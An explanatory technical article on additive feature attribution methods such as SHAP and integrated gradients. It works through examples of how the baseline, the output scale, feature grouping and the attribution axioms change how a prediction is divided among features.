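# Additive feature attribution: the baseline, the division of a prediction into feature contributions, and the axioms

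## What an additive attribution is

An additive feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a number. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income and age and return the probability that the applicant defaults on a loan. The attribution consists of a reference number and one signed amount for each feature, which add up to the model's output for that applicant. The explanation is local, meaning that it applies only to that applicant. The same feature can raise the output for one person and lower it for another.

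*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the Titanic's passenger list. With no information about a passenger, the chance of survival is 32%. A naive Bayes model puts one woman's chance at 67%. Her sex is the only feature that raised it. Travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier whose equation becomes a sum when one takes its logarithm, so the contributions can be read directly from that sum. Most models have no such form, so an attribution method has to construct the sum.

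### The definition

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, which they call the explanation model. Its inputs are switches, one for each feature:

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi zi

Here f is the model and x is the input whose prediction is being explained. The sum runs over the M features of x. z is a list of M values, where zi is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent. φi is the contribution of feature i, and φ0 is the base value, which g equals when every feature is absent. When every feature is present, g equals φ0 plus all the contributions, and this total should equal f(x).

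A switch can represent a raw column of data, a word in a text or a patch of an image. Lundberg and Lee therefore call a row of switches a simplified input, and use a function hx to turn it back into something the model can process. They write x' for the simplified input that corresponds to x. From here on, x' means the baseline, as it does in much of the other literature.

The definition specifies only the form of the explanation. Lundberg and Lee require the sum to approximate f(x) for every method in the class, and they treat exact equality as a further property. LIME, which fits the contributions by regression on altered copies of the input, has the additive form, but its sum is not guaranteed to equal f(x).

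Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an absent feature needs a substitute value. The simplest source of these values is a second complete input, the baseline x'. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by how people assign blame. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition networks, they take a black image as the natural baseline.

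Once there is a baseline, every combination of switches has a definite output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it as

v(S) = f(xS; x'N∖S)

where N is the set of all features and S the set of those that are present. In words: take the values of the features in S from the explained input, take the rest from the baseline, and run the model. This v is the value function. When S is empty, v is f(x'), which is the base value. When S contains everything, v is f(x). The difference between the two is the amount that the contributions have to divide. There are 2 to the power M sets S, while g has only M + 1 numbers to set, so g cannot in general reproduce v for every combination. Completeness, the requirement that the contributions sum to the prediction minus the base value, ties g to v at the two ends and nowhere else.

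Some methods replace the single baseline with a reference population, which is a set or distribution of inputs, and use the model's mean output over it as the base value. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the example of predicting the probability that a person crashes their car. The contributions add up to the difference between that person's predicted probability and the mean predicted probability over everyone with a driving licence.

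### A linear model worked in full

Suppose a model is f = 2a + 3b + 1. The baseline is the mean of each feature over the reference population, a = 4 and b = 1. The input to be explained is a = 5, b = 3.

The base value is f(4, 1) = 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The prediction is f(5, 3) = 10 + 9 + 1 = 20. There are 8 units to divide. Switching a from 4 to 5 adds 2, and switching b from 1 to 3 adds 6. The attribution is

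20 = 12 + 2 + 6

The order of switching doesn't change the features' contributions. Switching a first takes the output from 12 to f(5, 1) = 14 and then to 20. Switching b first takes it from 12 to f(4, 3) = 18 and then to 20. In both orders, a adds 2 and b adds 6.

For a linear model with intercept β0 and weights βj, Aas and colleagues give the general form:

φ0 = β0 + Σ βj E[xj] and φj = βj (xj − E[xj])

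E[xj] is the mean of feature j. In the sum, the terms with the means cancel, leaving β0 + Σ βj xj, which is f(x). A contribution is thus a weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature with a large weight can have a small or negative contribution. If b were 0 in the explained input, its contribution would be 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. Aas and colleagues prove the formula for independent features, with absent features averaged over the population. If the pair of means is used as a single baseline, the formula follows by direct substitution, whether or not the features are independent.

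The 2017 paper has a misprint here. Its corollary for linear models gives the same contributions but sets φ0 to the intercept alone. In the example the intercept is 1, so φ0 and the contributions add up to 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the prediction is 20. The missing 11 is the weighted sum of the means, 2 × 4 + 3 × 1. The printed base value is correct only when that sum is zero, for example because every feature has been centred on a mean of zero, or because the terms cancel, as they would here with means of 3 and −2.

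The corollary also conflicts with the rest of the paper. In the proceedings version, Lundberg and Lee define φ0 as the output with all simplified inputs switched off, and elsewhere they start the explanation from the expected output. Both values are 12 in this example. The intercept would be the correct base value if the baseline were a = 0 and b = 0, but the contributions would then be 10 and 9. The corollary therefore combines the base value of the zero baseline with the contributions of the mean baseline. Its contributions are correct and can still be used to rank the features, but adding them to its base value does not give the prediction.

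### Why a nonlinear model needs a rule of division

For f = ab, the product of two features, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the explained input (1, 1). An additive attribution divides this difference of 1 between a and b.

An obvious method is to remove each feature in turn and record how much the output drops. Setting a back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does setting b back to 0. The two drops sum to 2, twice the amount to be divided. Adding each feature alone to the baseline attributes too little, because f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0. Each feature then receives 0, and the output of 1 remains unexplained.

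The same difficulty arises whenever people share a joint payment. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 only if every member takes part. The group loses the whole 1 if any member leaves, but it cannot pay every member 1.

Removal can also understate a feature's contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of 1 OR 1, where OR returns 1 if at least one of its values is 1. If either value is hidden, the other still makes the result 1. A method that removes one feature at a time would therefore assign both values a contribution of zero, even though together they determine the result.

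One solution is to switch the features on one after another, record what each adds at its turn, and average over all the orders. For the product of a and b, there are two orders. In each, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature averages ½ and the two averages sum to 1. This average is called the Shapley value, or baseline Shapley when there is a single baseline.

| Features present | v for 2a + 3b + 1 | g for 2a + 3b + 1 | v for ab | g for ab |
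|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 14 | 14 | 0 | ½ |
| b only | 18 | 18 | 0 | ½ |
| a and b | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

For the linear model, the explanation matches the value function in every row. For the product, it matches in the first and last rows but is off by ½ in the middle two. No other choice of contributions would match every row, because if the contributions of a and b are each 0 alone, their sum is also 0, while the product's value with both is 1.

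Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same division differently. They split the change in output into each feature's effect alone and the additional effects of combinations of features, then divide each combination's effect equally among its features. In the product, a and b have no effect alone and their combination adds 1, so each gets ½. In 1 OR 1, they average each hidden value over 0 and 1 with equal weight, which makes the base value ¾. Knowing either value raises the output to 1, a gain of ¼, and knowing both gives the same gain. The combination's effect is therefore ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¼, and each feature gets ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛. The total is ¾ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.

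Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input. It too gives ½ to each feature of the product.

### Where the idea comes from

Averaging over orders comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form groups called coalitions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, and Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) calls it a measure of the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* presents it through Shapley's axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet, and gives the only formula that satisfies them all.

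Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions. The features became the players, and the change in the model's output became the payoff to divide. Two earlier methods that worked with any classifier removed only one feature at a time, so they failed on 1 OR 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 version examined all subsets of features but retrained the classifier for each subset. Their 2010 version leaves the classifier unchanged and averages its output over the possible values of the hidden features. It also uses a random sample instead of the full enumeration, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

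Lundberg and Lee extended this line of work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and showed a year later that six existing methods fit the definition above. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations. Shapley regression values retrain a linear model on every subset of features, Shapley sampling values estimate the average from a sample, and Quantitative Input Influence includes a nearly identical sampling scheme. The other three, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, had not been derived from game theory, but each yields a starting value and one number per feature. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the prediction backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee named their own proposal SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

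Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still use the additive form to describe LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients in common terms. They say the methods differ in how they compute the contributions.

### The axioms in plain words

Many sets of numbers have the right sum, so researchers compare methods by axioms, which are general conditions that an attribution should meet. Several axioms have more than one name because game theorists and machine-learning researchers arrived at them separately.

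| Axiom | Requirement | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The contributions sum to the prediction minus the base value. | Efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta |
| Dummy | A feature that the model does not use gets a contribution of zero. | Sensitivity (b), null player |
| Symmetry | Two features that play the same part in the model, with equal values in the explained input and in the baseline, get equal contributions. | Symmetry-preserving |
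| Linearity | The contributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the contributions for each model. | Additivity, for plain sums |
| Missingness | A feature that is absent from the explained input gets a contribution of zero. | None |
| Consistency | If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination, its contribution does not fall. | Strong monotonicity, in game theory |
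| Implementation invariance | Two models that compute the same function get the same contributions, however they are built. | None |

Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of how the problem is framed, because the aim is to divide the whole difference between two outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan add that completeness matters most where people use the model's score as a quantity, as in setting insurance premiums, and less where they only want the top label. They also define sensitivity (a), whose name makes it easy to confuse with the dummy axiom. It requires that when the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero contribution. Completeness implies this, since the one changed feature must then account for the entire difference.

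Completeness and symmetry together determine the contributions in the product example without any averaging. Symmetry requires the two contributions to be equal, because swapping a and b does not change ab and both features are 1 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline. Completeness requires them to sum to 1. Every method that satisfies both axioms therefore gives ½ and ½, so the agreement between baseline Shapley and integrated gradients on this example is not evidence that they agree elsewhere. At the input (1, 3), the two features have different values, so symmetry no longer applies and the two axioms do not determine the division.

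The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature the model does not use. If the bank's model ignores postcode, postcode gets zero for every applicant. Missingness also gives zeros, but because of the input being explained. Lundberg and Lee state it for switches that are already off in that input, such as the switch for a word that a text does not contain. Sarpong and Commey restate it for a feature whose value equals its baseline value. In the linear example, the contribution of a for an applicant with a = 4 would be 2 × (4 − 4) = 0, even though a has a weight of 2 in the model.

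In game theory, the dummy axiom applies to the value function v, but a person reading an attribution wants it to hold for the model f. With a single baseline, the axiom for v guarantees this, because switching on a feature that f does not depend on never changes v. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this guarantee can fail when v averages over the values that absent features tend to take alongside the present ones.

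Linearity allows a composite model to be explained piece by piece. The model 10ab + 2a + 3b outputs 15 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The product part gives 10 × ½ = 5 to each feature, and the linear part adds 2 for a and 3 for b, so the contributions are 7 and 8. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the axiom by arguing that an attribution is a kind of forced linearisation of the model, so it should at least preserve the linear structure the model already has.

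Consistency compares two models at the same input. If the model changes from ab to ab + a, feature a adds 1 instead of 0 when b is off, and 2 instead of 1 when b is on, so its contribution must not go down. Baseline Shapley raises that contribution from ½ to 1½ and leaves b's at ½, and the two sum to the new output, 2. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the meaning of a switched-off feature is fixed, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with completeness, missingness and consistency.

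Implementation invariance requires that an attribution not depend on how a programmer or a training run built the function. For example, ab equals ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2 for all a and b, so replacing one formula with the other should not change the attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note that a network with more parameters than it needs can arrive at the same function with different internal values, depending on where its training started, and they see no reason for the explanations to differ. Any method that uses only the outputs v(S) satisfies the axiom, but methods that pass quantities backwards through the layers of a network can violate it.

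## Choosing the output and the features to explain

The contributions add up only for the number that f returns, and most classifiers compute several numbers that f could return. A loan model may compute a log-odds score, convert it into a probability of default, and compare that probability with a cut-off to reach a decision. Once the lender knows whether the applicant repaid, it can also compute the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. Before computing an attribution, the user has to choose one of these numbers and decide what counts as one feature. Columns of a table can be treated separately or in groups, and an image or a text can be divided into smaller or larger pieces.

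### One classifier on two scales

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Suppose a classifier computes

z = −4 + 4a + 2b and p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

where z is the log-odds. The explained input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 |
| a only | 0 | 0.500 |
| b only | −2 | 0.119 |
| a and b | 2 | 0.881 |

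On the log-odds scale, a contributes 4 and b contributes 2, whichever is switched on first. On the probability scale, the order matters. Switching on a adds 0.482 if b is off and 0.762 if b is on, which averages to 0.622. Switching on b adds 0.101 if a is off and 0.381 if a is on, which averages to 0.241. The baseline probability plus these two averages equals the prediction, 0.018 + 0.622 + 0.241 = 0.881.

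The difference comes from the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into probabilities. The curve is steep near a probability of ½ and almost flat near 0 and 1, so the same 2 units of log-odds from b raise the probability more once a has moved the score to the steep part. Alone, a adds 0.482 to the probability and b adds 0.101, or 0.583 in total, but together they add 0.863. The remaining 0.280 is an interaction that is absent on the log-odds scale, and the Shapley value gives each feature half of it.

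There is no simple way to convert one set of contributions into the other. Applying the logistic curve to each log-odds contribution gives 0.982 and 0.881, which add up to more than 1. Multiplying both by 0.863/6 gives 0.575 and 0.288, which have the right sum but are not the Shapley values of the probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses rescaled log-odds contributions for a tree model, and its plots over many inputs rank the important features differently on the two scales. The ranking can change because the rescaling factor differs between inputs.

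Other outputs of the same classifier give other divisions:

| Output | At the baseline | At the explained input | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.241 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.6 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Decision, cut-off 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log loss, if the event occurred | 4.02 | 0.13 | −2.66 | −1.23 |

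The log loss is −ln p when the event occurred, so a feature with a negative contribution improved the prediction. If the event had not occurred, the loss would be −ln(1 − p) and both contributions would be positive.

### Which scale suits which question

Log-odds suit a user who wants to know how strongly each feature counted as evidence in the model's prediction. A contribution of 4 multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 55, whatever the other features are. In some models the log-odds are already a sum over the features. For naive Bayes, the classifier in the Titanic example, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that each feature's log-odds term differs from its Shapley value by the same amount for every person.

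*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, recommends explaining the log-odds for another reason. In its example, the log-odds are x1 + x2 and both features are zero at the baseline, where the probability is ½. At (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, and x1 gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, but the features split the rise and get 0.25 each. The value of x1 has doubled but its contribution has halved. This is misleading for someone comparing contributions across inputs, but accurate for someone who only wants to know what moved the probability, since either feature would have been enough.

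Explaining the probability suits a user who acts on it. If p is the chance that a borrower defaults and the lender would lose all of a 10,000 loan, the expected loss is 10,000p. Since a contributes 0.622 to p, by linearity it contributes 10,000 × 0.622, or 6,220, to the expected loss. The log-odds contributions can't be converted into money in this way.

Kumar and Chandran (2021) argue in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the output to explain should match the model's use. It should be the probability when the model is used to estimate default rates, and the yes-or-no decision when it is used to accept or reject applications. But they also point out that the decision jumps at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides can get very different explanations. In the table above, moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 leaves the applicant's decision unchanged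 but reduces b's contribution from ½ to 0.

Kumar and Chandran also measured how often the scales disagree. They simulated a million inputs with two independent, normally distributed features. The mean log-odds was 1, and the features' effects on the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. Contributions to the log-odds and to the probability had different signs in 10.7% of cases, and the top feature differed in 5.5%. For the log-odds and the decision, the signs differed in 23.9% of cases and the top feature in 10.8%. When the standard deviations were a hundredth of that size, the log-odds and the probability almost always agreed, because a short stretch of the logistic curve is nearly straight.

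A feature's contribution can have different signs in log-odds and in probability, even though the probability always rises with the log-odds, because these contributions compare the input with a population average. Suppose the log-odds are 2 + a, and a is −2, 0 or 2 with equal frequency. For someone with a = 0, the log-odds equal the average, so the contribution is 0. The probability is 0.881, but the average probability is only 0.788, so the contribution is +0.093. If a is slightly below 0, the log-odds contribution is negative while the probability contribution is still positive. The signs always agree when there is a single baseline and the log-odds are a sum of one term per feature.

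Because of the same curvature, converting a base value from log-odds to a probability does not give the mean probability. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, consider log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The mean log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the mean probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

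### Several classes

A model with many classes usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pc = e^zc / Σk e^zk

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, but the contributions to a single logit can change.

Suppose a classifier's logits are 3a + 2b for cat, 2b for dog and 2b for horse. For the input (a, b) = (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the contributions to the cat logit are 3 from a and 2 from b. But b adds 2 to all three logits, so it has no effect on the softmax probabilities. The dummy axiom doesn't require b's contribution to be zero, because the cat logit depends on b.

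Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to all the logits can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any probability. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", but observe that the gradients of ordinary trained networks look highly structured. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding such a function to every logit of an image classifier. This strongly distorted the heatmaps for the logits but left those for the softmax outputs unchanged. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless take the target class's logit as the output for problems with several classes, and they don't include the output among the five choices by which they classify attribution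 methods.

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of all the logits from each one. In the example, the mean is a + 2b, so the centred logits are 2a for cat, −a for dog and −a for horse. Feature b now gets zero for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same correction after computing the contributions, by subtracting each feature's mean contribution over all classes. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) takes the whole set of centred logits as the output. The centred logits determine the probabilities uniquely and, unlike the probabilities, are additive wherever the original logits were. If all classes share the same reference population, each feature's contributions sum to zero across the classes, as 2, −1 and −1 do here. With two classes, the centred logit is half the log-odds.

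To explain why the model chose one class over another, a user should attribute the difference between the two classes' logits, which equals ln(p1/p2). Any amount common to both logits cancels in this difference. Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6. They ranked the pixels by their contribution to class 8 minus their contribution to the target class, then erased up to 20% of the image in that order.

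The difference between two logits can also correct a misreading of centred logits, which give every class equal weight, however improbable. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit for cat, 3 to dog and −10 to horse. The mean is −2, so its centred contribution to cat is +3. But if horse was already almost impossible, the feature lowers the probability of cat, because dog gained more. The feature contributes −2 to the difference between the cat and dog logits, which has the right sign.

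Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) explain all the class probabilities at once in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*. Each feature's contribution is a probability distribution over the classes, and they combine contributions by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1. They prove that their division is the only one with linearity, symmetry and completeness under these operations. In the cat example, all three classes have probability ⅓ at the baseline. Feature a contributes (0.909, 0.045, 0.045), and b contributes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which changes nothing. Taking the logarithms of a's three numbers and subtracting their mean gives 2, −1 and −1, so for the same value function, this method and centred logits give the same explanation in different units.

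### What counts as one feature

With a baseline of zeros, the function f = abc at (1, 1, 1) outputs 1 only when all three features are present, so the last one switched on adds the whole 1. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so its average contribution is ⅓. If the user treats a and b as one feature, with a single switch for both, there are only two orders, and the group is last in one of them. The group gets ½ instead of the combined ⅔ that a and b received as separate features, and c rises from ⅓ to ½.

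More generally, if an output of 1 requires t features and k of them form a group, those k features get k/t in total when treated separately and 1/(t − k + 1) as a group. These amounts are equal only when k is 1 or t. So for Shapley values, grouping can change a total only when an interaction joins at least two features inside the group with at least one outside it. In the linear model 2a + 3b + 1, or in ab + c with a and b grouped, the group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions.

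This matters for one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, warn that an explanation can attribute a low cancer risk both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. They add up the contributions of a category's columns to get the total for a category such as race. That total can differ from the contribution of the category as a single feature. Suppose a model returns 1 only for a person who owns a home, does not rent and has a high income, and the baseline is a renter with a low income. If the columns "own" and "rent" are switched separately, this is the abc example, and the two housing columns get ⅔ in total. Housing as one feature gets ½. Switching the columns separately also produces inputs in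 which a person both owns and rents, or does neither.

Numerical columns can be tied together in the same way. In credit records, utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three gives a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat them as one block. They also note that the grouping affects the result. Their method measures what a block adds once the rest of the record is known, and utilization on its own would add nothing because balance and limit already determine it.

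Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of a related choice, merging values within one feature. They trained a model on census records to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. For one person, age had a contribution of 0.99 and ranked first. When they divided ages into 12 equal bands and replaced each exact age with its band's median, the contribution fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth, although the model and explanation method stayed the same. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the contribution of race close to zero. A company could use such merging to hide its model's reliance on a protected attribute. But part of the effect occurs simply because replacing a person's age with the band's median slightly changes the model's input. In other experiments in the paper, the rank of age moved by as much as 20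 places, but the model was also retrained on the new bands, so those results combine a change of model with a change of explanation.

For images, the user chooses pixels or regions as the features. Suppose a model recognises a dog only when nine patches of its face and one patch of its collar are all visible. If each patch is a feature, the face gets 9/10 of the credit in total. If the face and the collar are the two features, each gets ½. If the model needed every piece, dividing only the face into more patches would raise its share further, but cutting each of the ten patches into four would leave it at 36/40, or 9/10. Pixels or small patches suit a user who wants to find where the model's evidence lies, and regions suit one who has already named the objects to compare.

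Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Hiding one fragment can leave a string that isn't a word, so a user interested in the wording would normally treat each whole word as one feature. A user who wants to know which of three retrieved documents an answer depended on should treat each document as one feature. Adding up the contributions of a document's words can give a different result, because words in one document can interact with words in another. The user must also choose the output to explain. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. By linearity, a feature's contributions to the token log-probabilities add up to its contribution to the log-probability of the whole answer, which is not true for probabilities.

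Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed feature contributions for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each video frame and each word was one feature, and the output was the logit of an answer letter. They divided each question's contributions by the largest one, which puts different models on a similar scale but does not remove an amount that a feature adds to every letter. They then compared the video, the question and the answer options by the sum and by the average of the absolute contributions of the features in each part. For FrozenBiLM on one dataset, the answer options had the largest share by the sum, with 58%, against 33% for the question and 9% for the video. By the average, the question had the largest share, with 46%, followed by the video with 31% and the answer options with 23%.

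Splitting a feature can also increase a sum of absolute values, because opposite contributions within the feature no longer cancel as they do in a signed sum. If one half of a frame contributes +0.5 and the other half −0.5, the signed total is 0, but the absolute values add up to 1.

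## Choosing a single baseline input

After choosing an output and a set of features, the user chooses the baseline x'. A different baseline can give a very different attribution. For f = ab at the explained input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives ½ to each feature. The output at the baseline (1, 0) is also 0, so the total to divide is still 1. But a is now 1 in both the baseline and the explained input, so it gets no credit, and the attribution is (0, 1).

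For a product, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree whatever the baseline (a', b') is:

φa = (a − a')(b + b')/2 and φb = (b − b')(a + a')/2

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −½ | 1½ |
| (½, ½) | ¼ | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first four baselines give the same output, but the contribution of a ranges from −½ to 1. For the baseline (2, 0), the contribution is negative because a falls from 2 to 1 between the baseline and the explained input, which lowers the product whenever b is positive.

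### Features that equal their baseline value

A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero under the missingness axiom, as restated for baselines, however much the model uses that feature. In baseline Shapley, changing such a feature from its baseline value to its actual value leaves the input unchanged. In integrated gradients, the formula multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by xi − x'i, which is zero for such a feature.

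Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a user explains its predictions with a baseline of all zeros, a patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, but blood sugar would get none of the predicted risk. Suppose the risk is (s − 5)², where s is blood sugar and 5 is a healthy level. With a baseline of 0, the dying patient's blood sugar contributes 0 and a healthy patient's contributes −25. With a baseline of 5, the contributions are +25 and 0. Both pairs are arithmetically correct, but only the second compares patients with a healthy person.

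The same thing happens in images. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale, even if the classifier relies on them. A white baseline would allow attribution to the black parts but not the white ones, so every constant colour has this problem. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing features that should get no credit. But a black pixel can be either a missing feature or part of the animal.

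In tabular data, the problem affects columns that record whether something is present. A loan model might have a column that is 1 for applicants with a past bankruptcy and 0 for the rest. With a baseline of zeros, having no bankruptcy always contributes zero, even when it is the reason for a good score. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to the zero baseline in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*.

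### The candidates

| Baseline | Question that the attribution answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why does the output differ from the output for an input of zeros? | Zero can be an extreme or arbitrary value. |
| Feature means | Why does the output differ from the output for an average input? | The average may not resemble any real input. |
| Constant-colour image | What did the pixels that differ from this colour add? | Pixels of that colour get zero. |
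| Blurred copy of the image | What did fine detail add to the coarse picture? | Smooth areas get little. |
| Mask token, padding token or zero embedding | What did these words add to a text with blanks? | The model may respond to the blanks themselves. |
| Normal physical state | Why does the forecast differ from the forecast for normal conditions? | Several states can count as normal. |
| Input with a neutral prediction | What moved the output away from the neutral value? | Many inputs share that value. |
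| Real comparison case | Why did this case get a different output from that one? | The answer holds only for that pair. |

The meaning of a baseline of zeros depends on how the programmer has encoded the data. Many programmers standardise features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes an input of zeros the average input. In the linear model 2a + 3b + 1, a has the larger contribution when the baseline is raw zeros, but b has the larger contribution when the baseline is the means.

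The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on the feature's units. Sundararajan and Najmi list an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius must leave its attribution unchanged. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients satisfy it, provided that the user converts the baseline along with the input. Using 0 as the baseline in both units does not meet this condition, because 0°F is about −17.8°C. If a model adds 2 to its output for every degree Celsius, a temperature of 20°C contributes 40 against a baseline of 0°C and about 75.6 against a baseline of 0°F.

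The means have a different weakness, because the average input may never occur. If 60% of people own their home and 40% rent, the average person has 0.6 in the "own" column and 0.4 in the "rent" column. The output for the average input also generally differs from the average output. If half the population is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), the product ab is ¼ at the mean input (½, ½) but averages ½ over the population.

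### Text

Language models turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. To blank out a word, a user can replace it with a padding token, the filler that brings short texts to a common length, or with a mask token, the placeholder that some models learn to fill in during training. The user can also set the word's embedding to zeros. These blanks can affect a model differently. A model trained to fill in masks may infer the hidden word from its neighbours, and a model trained on texts with padding only at the end may respond unpredictably to padding in the middle.

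Sundararajan and colleagues chose the zero embedding as their baseline for text. They observe that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so they use a zero embedding to represent a complete lack of importance, although no real text has one. They used this baseline to explain a network that classifies questions by the type of answer wanted. As expected, the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. For a translation system, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers, which could get no credit for the translation because they were the same in the baseline and the actual input.

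A user can also compare one text with another. Suppose a sentiment model multiplies two numbers, one for the adjective and one for the word before it. The adjective's number is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for a blank. The other number is −1 for "not" and 1 for "very" or a blank. "Not good" then scores −1.

| Baseline | Score | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
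| Two blanks | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "very good" | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The low score for "not good" is due to "not" if the baseline is "very good", and to "good" if the baseline is "not bad". If the baseline is two blanks, "good" gets an attribution of zero even though it differs from its baseline value. It raises the score by 1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, and these two effects average to zero.

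### Physical data

Forecasting models rarely have an input that means "nothing". Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. Setting all three variables to zero gives a possible but unstable state that lies off the butterfly. An attribution with that baseline explains how a forecast differs from the forecast for a state that the system never visits. The usual alternative is the mean state, but the system may never visit that either.

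The results of Higgs and colleagues also show that variables close to their baseline values can get little credit even where the forecast is very sensitive to them. Near the centre of the butterfly, the first two variables are close to zero, and a small change in either can move the forecast to the other wing, so the gradient of the network's output is largest there. But when they multiplied each variable by its gradient, which is a one-step approximation to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, those two variables got little credit near the centre. Integrated gradients with the mean state as baseline gave all three variables little importance there. The gradient measures how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in the variables, while the attributions measure how much the forecast changed because the variables differ from the baseline, and that difference is small near the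 centre.

For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest using as the baseline the climatological mean for the date, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). The climatological mean suits questions about why tomorrow will be warmer than usual, while another ensemble member suits questions about why one run predicts a storm and another doesn't.

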